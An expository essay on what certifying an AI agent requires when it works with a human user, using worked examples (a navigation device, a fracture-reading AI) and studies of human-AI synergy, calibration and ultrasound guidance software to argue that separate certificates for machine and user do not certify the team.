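# Certifying human-machine teams: how the user's identity and role change what must be shown about an AI agent

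## What is a certification of an AI agent, and what makes a human and a machine a team?

Certification is a formal statement, by a body with the authority to make it, that something meets a standard for an intended use. Aircraft need certification before they carry passengers, and physicians need it before they treat patients. Regulators, armed forces and standards bodies are now working out what certifying an AI agent would require. The agent here is the AI system being considered for certification, such as software that marks suspicious spots on a scan or a program that steers a drone.

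Most such agents work with somebody. A radiologist looks at the scan the agent has marked and decides, and an operator watches the drone and may take over. The result depends on both the agent and the user, meaning whoever works with it. The user's identity matters (novice or expert, trained or untrained, a person or another machine), and so does the user's role, which may be to operate the agent, supervise it, take over from it, configure it or delegate work to it. A human-machine team is one or more people and one or more machine agents that depend on each other's work on a shared task. Evidence about the agent alone does not show how such a team will perform, so it is unclear how much assurance a certificate for the agent can give the people who will use it.

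### Certificates and the evidence behind them

ISO and IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard, defines certification as third-party attestation. Attestation means issuing a statement that the object has been shown to fulfil specified requirements. A third party is independent of the supplier and has no interest in the object as a user. A supplier's statement about its own product is called a "declaration", and a statement about the certifying body's competence is called "accreditation". Before certifying an object, an assessor collects samples or data, determines the object's characteristics by testing, inspection or audit, reviews the findings and decides whether the requirements have been shown to be met. The object can be a product, a system, a person "or any combination thereof", so a certificate could cover a pilot and an autopilot together.

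Read strictly, this definition excludes some of the best-known certifiers. ISO/IEC class consumer-protection regulators and government purchasing bodies as organisations that represent users, which makes them second parties, and the standard has no term for a second party's attestation. Ordinary usage is wider, and *Certifiable Artificial Intelligence Through Data Fusion* (Blasch, Bin and Liu, 2021) counts the airworthiness decisions of the US Federal Aviation Administration as certification. For airborne software, the agency relies on DO-178C, a standard from the industry body RTCA. The paper also concludes from MIL-STD-882E, the US military standard for system safety, that a certificate comes with an acceptable level of risk, which need not be zero.

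Four more terms describe the evidence. In NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the US standards institute, evaluation is the umbrella term for finding out, by a documented method, whether or how far something meets documented criteria. Testing is evaluation by a strictly specified and repeatable procedure. Verification is evaluation of a product against its specification, and validation is evaluation against the needs of its intended use. For example, if a satellite-navigation device's specification requires the shortest legal route, a device that finds that route in every trial passes verification. It may still fail validation at a delivery firm whose vans are too tall to pass under the bridges along the way. NIST adds that validation, unlike verification, requires insight into the user.

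None of this is quite settled. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for putting together assessments, invited comments on the definitions of these four words until 6 October 2026.

Defence ministries call the whole activity "test and evaluation". Developmental testing informs the design while the system is being developed, and operational testing determines whether the system is effective and suitable in realistic use. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) assigns the operational tests of AI-enabled systems to operational test agencies. For systems under oversight, only a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can approve exceptions. Under the manual, testers may examine the AI model as a standalone component, but they must examine it in interaction with the rest of the system and with the human-machine team. The evidence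 includes a test dataset that the developers never see, measures of usability and response time, and cognitive and physiological assessments of human operators.

The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, so it excludes the language-model agents that many people now mean by "agent". American testers also have a duty to evaluate the human-machine team but lack a mature set of measures for doing so. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that models and measures for human-autonomy teaming are "not yet comprehensive or mature", although the department's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) calls testing in that area critical for avoiding costly rework.

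### Tools and teammates

*Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021), a briefing from the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses, defines a human-machine team by three conditions, all of which must hold: the human and machine pursue the same goal, both affect the current state of the problem, and they coordinate their actions. A tool is not a teammate because it handles inputs rather than goals, needs direct instruction before it acts, and completes only its assigned functions. A person and a robot that search separate sections of a conflict zone for survivors share a goal and both change the situation, but they are not a team because neither adjusts to the other.

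Their example of a real team is a rescue at a collapsed building. A drone searches for survivors from above and alerts a ground robot, which pulls them from the rubble and brings them to a human medic. The medic has to cope with the order in which survivors arrive, which depends on where the drone searched, how it reported what it found and how the robot ranked the reports. Timing the drone's search and grading the medic's treatment separately would miss this dependence. Wojton and colleagues hold that nobody can predict a team's performance from knowledge of its individual members. They also warn against looking at mission outcomes alone, since a team can succeed even if one member performs badly. Evaluators should look at the capabilities the team brings to the task, the interaction during it and the resulting performance. The briefing supports the claim about prediction with earlier literature,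 not with an experiment of its own.

The line between tool and teammate is blurred in practice. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, places related terms on a scale of collaboration and autonomy. Human-machine interaction is low on both, human-machine collaboration is medium on both, human-machine teaming combines high collaboration with low to medium autonomy, and human-autonomy teaming is high on both. The satellite-navigation device is near the lower end. It accepts a destination, which is a kind of goal, and plans a new route when the driver misses a turn, but it can move the car only through the driver.

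A human-machine team differs from a person using a simple tool because the machine responds to the person's behaviour. The results of using a hammer also depend on who swings it, but the hammer doesn't respond to that person. A tester can list a simple tool's inputs and record its outputs, but in a team the machine's outputs vary with its partner. For example, a driver who keeps missing turns makes a navigation device plan routes from places where a careful driver never takes it.

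### Six questions and three approaches

Blasch and colleagues work on image fusion, the combination of pictures of one scene from different sensors, and they come to certification from there. They list six questions that the community has to resolve:

- *What* type of input data does the system receive?
- *Where* do the tests take place, in a laboratory or in the field?
- *When* does the assessment happen, beforehand on a static system or while the system runs?
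- *Who* must take part, that is, what user involvement does the evaluation require?
- *Which* system design or AI technique is under assessment?
- *How* do metrics determine that the system is ready?

The fourth question bears on teams, and its brief wording in the paper covers both whether any user must take part and, if so, which kind. The answer also constrains the sixth question, because without users an evaluator can collect only measures of performance, which describe what the machine does, such as the accuracy of its detections. A measure of effectiveness describes what the team achieves, such as the usefulness of the decisions that follow. Blasch and colleagues give the receiver operating characteristic, a curve that plots a detector's hits against its false alarms, as an example of a performance measure. The curve describes only the machine's output, and a person or another system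 must still decide what to do with it. Good performance measures do not guarantee good effectiveness measures. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank that studies defence policy, likewise cautions that technical measures of a module may not correlate directly with operational performance.

Human-machine teaming makes it even harder to say who the user is, because the agents in a team may include what Blasch and colleagues call "different users as agents or machine routines as agents". The user of a certified agent can therefore be another program that sends it queries and acts on the replies. In connection with a proposal called human-agent knowledge fusion, they raise the possibility of seeking to "certify the machine agent independently of the type of user", but they do not explain what that would mean.

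They distinguish three approaches to certification. The first sets quantitative bounds on performance, such as the accuracy of object detection in images or the signal-to-noise ratio of a sensor. The second, qualitative appreciation, concerns how the AI supports a decision. For example, a heat map shows where in an image the system has recognised an object, so the user can infer where to look. The third is documentation of use, a manual that sets out what the certified product is for. Only the first approach can do without a user, because the other two depend on someone reading the heat map correctly or following the manual.

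The process they propose has the same division. It goes from an idea through design and verification to validation, with a chance to stop or try again at each phase. The early phases rely mostly on measurements of the machine, while validation brings in questions about the human-machine team and the full range of operating conditions. Even verification, in their view, has to suit the domain. If an AI system raises an alarm in a building, a guard can walk over and check, but a surgeon in the middle of a complex operation may have no chance to correct the system's mistake, so the acceptable accuracy would differ even if the two systems were equally accurate.

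The paper's trial run uses the first approach. It compared two ways of fusing infrared and visible images, an older filtering method and a neural network, at three distances. At the first distance, the filter took 0.054 seconds and the network 40.783 seconds. The filter scored better on mutual information and the network on spatial frequency. The paper acknowledges that certifying a "method" is difficult when the metrics disagree or when visual preference is subjective. It suggests a narrower certification, for using image fusion rather than the visible image alone at distances below 4 kilometres. This limit is clear, but it is notional, based on a small sample, and makes no reference to a user.

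### Four claims behind one phrase

A little notation helps to keep such bounds apart from statements about teams. Let $Y(a,u,r,x)$ be the result of a task, scored from 0 to 1, when agent $a$ works with user $u$ in role $r$ in situation $x$. The intended use involves some mix of situations $D$, and the average result over that mix is

$$V(a,u,r) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,Y(a,u,r,x)\,].$$

Let $m(a,x)$ be a score for the agent's own output in situation $x$. Then $m$ is a measure of performance and $Y$ is a measure of effectiveness. Let $\mu$ and $\tau$ be the levels of $m$ and $Y$ that a standard requires.

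The satellite-navigation device from the earlier example is now used at a delivery firm with 100 couriers. The agent is the device, the user is a courier, and the role is to drive. $Y$ is 1 if the parcel arrives within the promised hour and 0 otherwise. All figures here are invented.

| Claim | In symbols | For the navigation device |
|---|---|---|
| Component claim | $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[m(a,x)] \ge \mu$ | On a set of test trips, 99% of the routes are legal and close to the fastest |
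| Claim for one named user | $V(a,u_0,r) \ge \tau$ | Maria, driving with the device, is on time on at least 95% of her trips |
| Average over a population $P$ | $\mathbb{E}_{u \sim P}[V(a,u,r)] \ge \tau$ | The 100 couriers are on time on at least 95% of trips on average |
| User-independent claim over a set $U$ | $V(a,u,r) \ge \tau$ for every $u$ in $U$ | Each of the 100 couriers is on time on at least 95% of trips |

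Suppose that 90 of the couriers are on time on 99% of their trips, and that the other ten, who do not understand the language of the spoken directions, are on time on 59%. The average is 95%, so the third claim is true, but the fourth is false. The fourth becomes true if the firm restricts $U$ to couriers who understand the directions, so a user-independent claim means little unless it specifies $U$.

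The fourth claim implies the second for any member of $U$, and the third for any population drawn from $U$, but neither the second nor the third implies the fourth. The component claim implies none of the others without further assumptions, because $m$ scores routes and $Y$ scores deliveries, so the ten late couriers may have received excellent routes. The component claim also depends on the users. Drivers who miss turns create situations that other drivers do not, and if the test trips in $D$ contain no missed turns, the 99% does not apply to the routes those drivers get.

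A user-independent claim sets a minimum that every user must reach, so a courier at 96% and one at 99% both satisfy it. Work on risk also distinguishes a minimum from an average. Wojton and colleagues adopt a definition of robustness under which decisions must be effective on average and also "safe enough under a wide range of possible scenarios". That definition sets a minimum across situations, whereas the fourth claim sets one across users. Meeting the fourth claim does not ensure a minimum across situations, because $V$ is an average over them and a courier at 97% may fail on every icy night. Where failure can kill people, a standard would need a minimum for both users and situations.

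All the claims about $V$ also assume a fixed role. The role changes if the user is a passenger reading the directions aloud to the driver, or a dispatcher planning other people's rounds with the device, and each new role would need its own evidence. The user $u$ need not be a person. A delivery robot that receives the directions as data has no trouble with the spoken language, but it may drive into roadworks that any courier would have noticed.

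"Certified independently of the user" can describe the first row of the table or the last. In the first row, the evaluator left users out, and a set of test trips is enough evidence. In the last row, the evaluator has to show something about every user in a stated set, including users nobody has tested. In NIST's terms, the first row calls for verification of a component and the last for validation across a range of users. The sentence from Blasch and colleagues permits both readings, since they mention tests "over different agents", which suggests the last row, but a bound such as their 4 kilometres belongs to the first. If a manager at the delivery firm buys the device because it is "certified independently of the user", and assumes the stronger meaning when the evidence supports only the weaker, the firm ends up with ten couriers who are late on four trips out of ten.

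## Why do a certified machine and a qualified user not make a certified team?

A firm worried about late couriers could ask for a certificate for the navigation device and one for each driver. Blasch and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, writing that certifying the human separately from the machine "does not necessarily certify the 'system'". They give no argument for this. They suggest the driver's licence as a model for human-machine teams, but a licence does not really certify the human separately, because the examiner assesses the learner driving a car that has already been certified.

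Their claim is correct, and a single yes-or-no decision is enough to show why.

### One decision and two certificates

Suppose that a doctor has to decide whether a scan shows a fracture. An AI agent gives its own answer, and the doctor makes the final decision. The AI alone is right on 90% of scans and the doctor alone on 80%, and each has a certificate that states this figure correctly. Their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to be wrong on the scans that the doctor misreads than on the others. (All these figures are invented.) The doctor always keeps an answer that the AI shares. There are then four kinds of scan:

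| AI | Doctor's first answer | Share of scans | The team is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | Always |
| Right | Wrong | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | If the doctor follows the AI |
| Wrong | Right | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | If the doctor does not follow the AI |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | Never |

Everything depends on the 26% of scans on which the two disagree. Let $c$ be the chance that the doctor follows the AI in a disagreement when the AI is right, and $w$ the chance that the doctor follows it when it is wrong. Together, $c$ and $w$ describe the doctor's reliance on the AI. The team's accuracy is

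$$0.72 + 0.18c + 0.08(1-w).$$

| What the doctor does in a disagreement | $c$ | $w$ | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the wrong side | 0 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Never follows the AI | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| Always follows the AI | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Usually follows it when it is right, less often when it is wrong | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.93 |
| Always picks the right side | 1 | 0 | 0.98 |

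The two certificates are the same in every row, and both are true. If a hospital requires 92% accuracy from the team, it can't tell from the certificates whether this doctor and this AI will reach that level.

The team beats the AI when $0.72 + 0.18c + 0.08(1-w) > 0.90$. Since $0.90 = 0.72 + 0.18$, this simplifies to

$$0.08(1-w) > 0.18(1-c).$$

The left side is the share of scans on which the doctor rightly overrules the AI, and the right side is the share on which the doctor wrongly overrules it. Because the AI is right in most disagreements, the doctor has to be selective about overruling it. A doctor who rejects 10% of the AI's correct answers in disagreements must reject more than 22.5% of its incorrect ones for the team to be more accurate than the AI alone. If the doctor rejects more than 44% of the correct answers, the team can't be more accurate than the AI even if the doctor also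 rejects every incorrect one.

Beating the doctor alone is much easier. It requires only $0.18c > 0.08w$, which holds for any doctor who sometimes follows the AI and does so equally often whether it is right or wrong. For such a doctor, $c = w$ and the team's accuracy is $0.80 + 0.10c$, which lies between the doctor's accuracy and the AI's. So a doctor who can't tell good advice from bad still gets augmentation (the team does better than the human alone) but never synergy (the team does better than both the human alone and the AI alone).

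A better AI can make the team worse. Suppose that the developer raises the AI's accuracy from 90% to 92%, and the doctor is so impressed that he or she stops checking and always follows it. The team is then right on 92% of scans, down from the 93% that a selective doctor reached with the old version. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites a user study in which an improved AI model led to worse team performance. Conversely, *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) reports team accuracy up to 9% higher with a set of specialised AI models than with a standard model, although each specialised model was less accurate on its own. A certifier who ranked these agents by their own accuracy would have put them in the wrong order for team accuracy.

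Besides reliance, the certificates omit how much the two members' errors overlap. Suppose the doctor misreads every scan that the AI gets wrong. Both are then wrong on 10% of scans, the doctor cannot correct the AI, and no pattern of reliance can raise the team's accuracy above 90%. The selective doctor's team falls from 93% to 89%. If the errors never overlap, the same doctor's team reaches 94%.

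Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that when two members' errors overlap enough, no rule for combining their answers and confidence can beat the better member. Their formula for the threshold is exact only for members who are barely better than chance, so it is unsafe to apply it to a doctor at 80% and an AI at 90%. The paper also shows that, whatever the overlap, a team that settles disagreements by coin toss has the average of its members' accuracies, which is the 0.85 in the table.

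### Formal conditions for synergy

The inequality for the doctor is a special case of a result by Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* They describe each decision with three digits, which show whether the human's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0). For example, 101 means the human was right, the AI was wrong and the final decision was right. The frequencies of the eight possible patterns are all we need to compare the team with its members.

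Suppose first that the final decision never departs from an answer that the human and the AI share, an assumption that Campagner and colleagues call Agreement. The team is right in patterns 111, 101 and 011, and the AI is right in patterns 111, 011 and 010. Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$\text{team accuracy} - \text{AI accuracy} = \Pr(101) - \Pr(010).$$

The same subtraction for the human gives $\Pr(011) - \Pr(100)$. Given Agreement, the team therefore achieves synergy exactly when two conditions hold. Human Correction, $\Pr(101) > \Pr(010)$, means that when the final decision sides with the human against the AI, the human is more often right than wrong. Algorithmic Correction, $\Pr(011) > \Pr(100)$, means that when the decision sides with the AI against the human, the AI is more often right than wrong. If the AI is the more accurate member, Human Correction is enough, because Algorithmic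 Correction then follows from it. For the selective doctor, $\Pr(101)$ is 0.048 and $\Pr(010)$ is 0.018, so the team's accuracy is three percentage points higher than the AI's.

People sometimes abandon their answer even when the AI gives the same one. Without Agreement, synergy requires both differences to exceed $\Pr(110) - \Pr(001)$, the net loss from overturning shared answers.

Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to seven clinical datasets. In each, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. Five studies used a simulated AI, while the X-ray and colorectal studies used real systems. The last two columns count the decisions in which clinicians overruled the AI.

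| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Rightly overruled the AI (101) | Wrongly overruled it (010) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 71 | 102 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy, small bowel | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 336 | 350 |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 494 | 345 |
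| Endoscopy, colorectal | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 954 | 251 |
| Spinal X-ray | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 45 | 9 |

The first four teams did better than the clinicians alone but worse than the AI, and in all four the clinicians overruled the AI wrongly more often than rightly. The other three teams achieved synergy. The largest gain came from the smallest study, which had seven orthopaedists and twelve images.

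In the four failures, clinicians lost accuracy mainly by ignoring good advice from the AI. This differs from the "dominance trap" that Campagner and colleagues see in these failures, in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. In their counts, when the AI was right and the clinician's first answer was wrong, clinicians switched to the AI's answer in only 16% of the MRI cases and in 34% to 41% of cases in the other three failures. When the AI was wrong and the clinician's first answer was right, they switched to its answer only 9% to 15% of the time. Clinicians may have ignored good advice partly because they were asked to commit to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's answer.

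The theorem identifies what synergy consists of, but it can't predict which teams will achieve it, which is the difficulty for certification. An assessor who tests the clinician and the AI on the same scans can learn how far their errors overlap, which two unrelated certificates don't show. But the assessor can observe the third digit, the final decision, only when the two work together.

### How often teams beat their better member

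Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments in which people worked with generative AI. Their October 2026 run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Each effect size is a Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone by g = 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61), a medium effect.

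Only 171 of the effect sizes, from 54 experiments, came with a test of the AI alone. In these, the teams did worse on average than the better of the human and the AI (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight outlying experiments shrinks the loss to −0.20. The coin-tossing doctor also produces augmentation without synergy, but the meta-analysis doesn't measure reliance, so it can't confirm that the teams' losses have the same cause.

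The averages are a poor guide to how any particular team will perform. An estimated 93% or so of the variation among the augmentation results, and about 94% among the synergy results, reflected real differences rather than chance (the $I^2$ statistic). The experiments differed in their people, tasks, AI systems and ways of working, so a certifier can't apply the −0.35 as a standard deduction. In one of the exploratory comparisons, synergy was greater when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task.

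The data are also somewhat uncertain because AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each step and regard this as a sanity check, not a formal reliability study. A second AI, from a different model family, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and it found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in another 30 papers.

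An older result makes the finding more credible. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of them with AI that was not generative. It found g = 0.64 for augmentation and −0.23 for synergy. The two sets of studies hardly overlap, so the pattern has persisted as the technology changed. The confidence intervals for synergy overlap, so the change from −0.23 to −0.35 is not evidence that teams have become worse.

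The 2024 analysis also found that the outcome depended on which member was stronger. When humans alone outperformed the AI, the teams beat both (g = 0.46), and when the AI outperformed the humans, the teams fell short of the AI (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the collection kept the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy the same across tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. On the reviews, people alone reached 55% and people with the AI 69%, so they would have done better to let the AI decide. On the birds, people alone reached 81% and people with the AI 90%. A certificate stating that the AI was 73% accurate would have been true for both tasks, even though the team beat the AI on only one of them. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are better at judging when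 to trust the AI, but the experiments didn't test this directly.

Synergy is possible with language models too. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes a stock-ordering experiment in which people advised by a language model scored 0.534 on average. When the people and the model worked separately, the better of the two averaged 0.484. All three arrangements also used recommendations from a conventional ordering algorithm.

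### Users who have had time to learn

A qualified user has normally had some training, whereas many people in these experiments were using the AI for the first time. Berger, Burton and colleagues re-analysed the 74 studies behind the 2024 result in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (2026, first posted in December 2025). The typical study had one session and no practice trials, and the median number of tasks was 30. Only ten of the 74 studies told participants whether their answers had been correct, and without that feedback a user has little chance to learn when the AI is reliable.

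Synergy averaged 0.12 in the conditions with feedback and −0.17 in those without. When the AI also explained its answers, synergy averaged 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. An explanation may make a wrong answer more persuasive unless the user has had a chance to learn how often such explanations mislead.

This is a reasonable objection to applying the meta-analyses to trained professionals, but the evidence for it is weak. The interval for synergy with feedback, −0.28 to 0.34, includes zero. None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so those that provided it may differ from the rest in other ways. The re-analysis also covers only the older collection, not the studies of generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*.

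Even if Berger and colleagues are right, that does not support certifying the doctor and the AI separately. A doctor who starts out tossing a coin and learns to be selective raises the team's accuracy from 85% to 93%, though the doctor's own accuracy and the AI's may not change. The team's result then depends on the doctor's experience with this particular AI, as well as on the kind of user the doctor is.

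### More informative certificates

A certificate could cover calibration as well as accuracy. A team member is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the cases to which the member assigns a 70% chance of a fracture do have one. If each member were certified as calibrated, a fixed rule could settle each disagreement, for instance by following whichever member is more confident, and nobody would need to study how the doctor relies on the machine.

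Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, study deterministic rules that turn the team members' calibrated probabilities into a yes or a no. They prove that any such rule will in some situations be less accurate than even the least accurate member, unless it essentially always follows the same member. This applies to averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and deferring to the most confident member.

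An invented example, modelled on their proof, shows how this can happen. Of ten patients, three are healthy, two have a fracture that only the doctor recognises, and five have a fracture that only the AI recognises.

- The AI is certain about the five. It can't tell the two from the healthy patients, so it gives these five people a 40% chance of a fracture and answers "no". It is right about eight patients out of ten.
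- The doctor is certain about the two. The other eight people look alike to the doctor, who gives each a 62.5% chance and answers "yes". The doctor is right about seven.
- On the three healthy patients, 62.5% is further from an even chance than 40%, so the rule follows the doctor and gets all three wrong. It is right about seven.

Now add ten more patients for whom the AI and the doctor swap places. Over all 20, the doctor and the AI are both perfectly calibrated and each right 15 times, but the rule is right only 14 times. The doctor's 62.5% is accurate over all the patients who receive it, but none of those on whom the AI disagrees has a fracture.

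Campagner and colleagues cite this theorem as a limit on rules that use only the members' overall accuracy, but it is stronger, because the rules it covers receive a calibrated probability for every case. It is limited to yes-or-no answers scored by the share that are correct. Peng and colleagues note that under a squared-error score, averaging the probabilities is never worse than the worst member. Unlike a fixed rule, a human user such as the doctor can also look at the scan again. The theorem restricts what an assessor can guarantee from information about each member separately, but a particular team may still do very well. Peng and colleagues conclude that a guarantee requires independent errors or data on how the members' predictions and the true outcomes occur together.

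Another option is to add a program that decides, case by case, whether the human or the AI should answer. Nalisnick and colleagues show that this preserves the calibration of both members but makes the team depend on the program, which has to identify the cases each member handles better. That becomes harder as the human's expertise grows, and impossible when the human uses information unavailable to the program, such as what a family doctor has learned about a patient over the years. Certifying the program would therefore require much the same evidence as certifying the team.

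### When separate certificates are enough

Aviation regulators have faced a similar problem with machines alone. In *Modular Certification*, Rushby (2001) observed that they certified aeroplanes as a whole and had no established basis for certifying software components apart from their use in a particular aircraft. In his slides *Compositional Certification*, Rushby explains that regulators examine the whole system and look inside every component because components interact. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies only aeroplanes, engines and propellers, with some weak mechanisms for reusable software. To certify components separately, Rushby proposed assume-guarantee contracts, which require a component to behave in a stated way as long as its surroundings meet stated conditions.

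Some conclusions about a team follow from separate certificates without any contract. If the user always keeps an answer that the AI shares, the team can be wrong only when at least one member is wrong, so its error rate can't exceed the sum of the members' error rates. For the doctor and the AI, that sum is 0.20 + 0.10, so the team is right at least 70% of the time, whatever the doctor does when they disagree and however their errors overlap. That guarantee is too low for a hospital that requires 92%. But if each member were right 99.9% of the time, the team would be right at least 99.8% of the time, and two separate certificates would be enough for a standard of 99%.

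This guarantee holds only if both certificates cover the cases the team will meet and the doctor reads scans as carefully with the AI as without it. The assumption about shared answers can also fail. In 16 of 288 decisions in the X-ray study, clinicians abandoned an answer that both they and the AI had right.

The theorem of Peng and colleagues allows another arrangement, in which the AI decides and the doctor overrides it only when certain. If the doctor is never wrong when certain, the team can't do worse than the AI alone. But certifying the doctor for this role would require showing that such errors never happen, which no finite number of test cases can establish.

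Separate evidence is also enough when no user can affect the result. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) argues for testing teams, but it accepts that an autonomous driving system needs thorough tests of its own. It also recommends standalone tests as a fast and cheap way to screen basic capabilities, and reserves tests with real participants mainly for systems close to deployment. When a driverless car has to brake for a pedestrian, its passengers have no part in the decision, so testing the car alone is enough. But if the car reaches the limit of what it can handle and signals a driver to take over, that test doesn't measure whether the driver will respond in time.

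## How does the evidence change with who the user is?

Whether a driver takes over in time depends partly on who is driving. Keeping the agent the same and changing the user shows most clearly how much the user's identity matters. The developer of an AI system for heart ultrasound came close to doing this.

### The same software with experts and novices

In a heart ultrasound, the operator has to hold a probe against the patient's chest at the right position and angle for each standard view of the heart. Specialists called sonographers need long training to do this well. Caption Health's program Caption Guidance analyses the live picture, shows the user how to move the probe and displays a running estimate of the image quality. It automatically saves a clip when it predicts that the image is good enough for a diagnosis. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in February 2020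 as an aid for medical professionals, including those without specialised ultrasound training.

Innolitics' *Caption Guidance*, a copy of the agency's decision summary, describes two clinical studies. In the first, sonographers scanned 50 patients with the software and then again without it, and three cardiologists graded the images, which were of comparable quality. The second is the trial that Narang, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Utility of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices to Acquire Echocardiograms*, report. Eight nurses with no ultrasound experience received two days of training, and each then scanned 30 patients with the software. Five cardiologists judged whether the examinations were good enough to assess ten features of the heart, including these six:

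| Feature | Share of the nurses' examinations that were good enough |
|---|---|
| Size of the left ventricle | 98.8% |
| Function of the left ventricle | 98.8% |
| Size of the right ventricle | 92.5% |
| Fluid around the heart | 98.8% |
| Tricuspid valve | 83.3% |
| Size of the inferior vena cava, a large vein | 57.5% |

The trial's success depended on the first four, and all of them met their targets.

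Trained sonographers could not have supplied this evidence, because they can get diagnostic images without the software and would do well even if its guidance were useless. Testing them could show that the software doesn't hinder experts, but not that someone who has never held a probe will understand an instruction to rotate it, carry it out on a real patient and notice when it hasn't worked.

The quality of the software's own output also varied with the user. Of the clips that the software saved automatically, 97.85% were good enough for a diagnosis when sonographers held the probe, and 93.8% when nurses did. The comparison is rough because the two studies had different patients and different panels of cardiologists, but we would expect a gap in this direction if nurses give the software worse pictures to choose from. A component claim tested only with experts could therefore overstate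 how well the component works for novices.

Another comparison from the nurses' trial is cleaner, because a sonographer scanned the same patients on the same equipment without the software. Caption Health fed both sets of scans to another of its programs, which estimates how much of the blood in the heart's main chamber leaves with each beat. The program needs two particular views of sufficient quality. It produced an estimate from 85.1% of the sonographers' examinations and 65.5% of the nurses'. So a nurse with the software can replace a sonographer for some purposes but does much worse for others.

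The trial had no group of nurses who scanned without the software, so it can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of the two days of training. *Limited echocardiogram acquisition by novice clinicians aided with deep learning* (Kumar, Baum and colleagues, 2025) did include an unguided group. In that study, 38 hospital residents were given a portable ultrasound device for two weeks, and half of the residents also had guidance software from a different company, UltraSight. Afterwards, the residents who had used the guidance software took five standard views in about two and a half minutes, compared with nearly four and a half for the others, and their images scored higher (a median of 15 compared with 11).

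But Kumar and colleagues ran the final test on a third company's device to measure transferable skill. Their result therefore shows that the guidance helped novices learn, not how well novices perform while using it. All the test scans were of one person. "Novice" was a loose category even here, since six of the 38 residents had already had some exposure to ultrasound courses.

The FDA now requires evidence about users for every product of this kind. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Acquisition and/or Optimization Guidance System* (2025), which wrote the conditions of the 2020 decision into federal regulations, requires a quantitative evaluation in "a representative user population". The developer must also have a training programme and show by usability testing that the programme works. The label must describe the intended users and their recommended training. The regulation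 thus makes the developer state the set $U$ used in the four claims about the navigation device, but does not require every member of $U$ to reach a minimum.

### Fifteen people from each user group

A representative population may contain several kinds of user, and a developer has to decide how many of each to test. The FDA's current guidance on testing devices with their users is *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), finalized in August. It replaced a 2016 edition with the same title. Both editions contain only recommendations, so a manufacturer may use another approach that satisfies the law.

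The 2016 edition defines a user as a person who operates or handles the device, which leaves out programs that use other programs. It lists characteristics that can affect how well someone uses a device, such as eyesight, dexterity, memory, literacy, experience with similar devices and willingness to learn a new one. Intended users may include doctors, nurses, patients, parents and the people who install or clean the device.

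Two user groups are distinct if they differ in ways that could affect how they use the device. According to RegDesk, a regulatory consultancy, the FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group. That number comes from the older edition of the FDA's guidance, so a manufacturer planning a test now should check it against the new one.

The reasoning behind such a number is simple. If a problem affects a share $p$ of users, the chance that at least one of $n$ randomly chosen participants runs into it is

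$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With 15 participants, this gives:

| Share of users affected | Chance that the problem appears in the test |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.14 |
| 5% | 0.54 |
| 10% | 0.79 |
| 20% | 0.96 |

A test with 15 people will thus probably reveal a common problem but miss a rare one. The formula also shows why each user group needs its own participants. Suppose a device has five user groups, and one of its symbols confuses 20% of medical assistants but nobody else. If the manufacturer tests 15 people, three from each group, the chance of discovering this problem is $1-0.8^3$, or 0.49. With 15 medical assistants, it is 0.96. To have the same chance in all five groups, the manufacturer needs 75 people.

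The number of people needed grows quickly as the groups become narrower. If the manufacturer also separates experienced from inexperienced users within each group, it needs 150.

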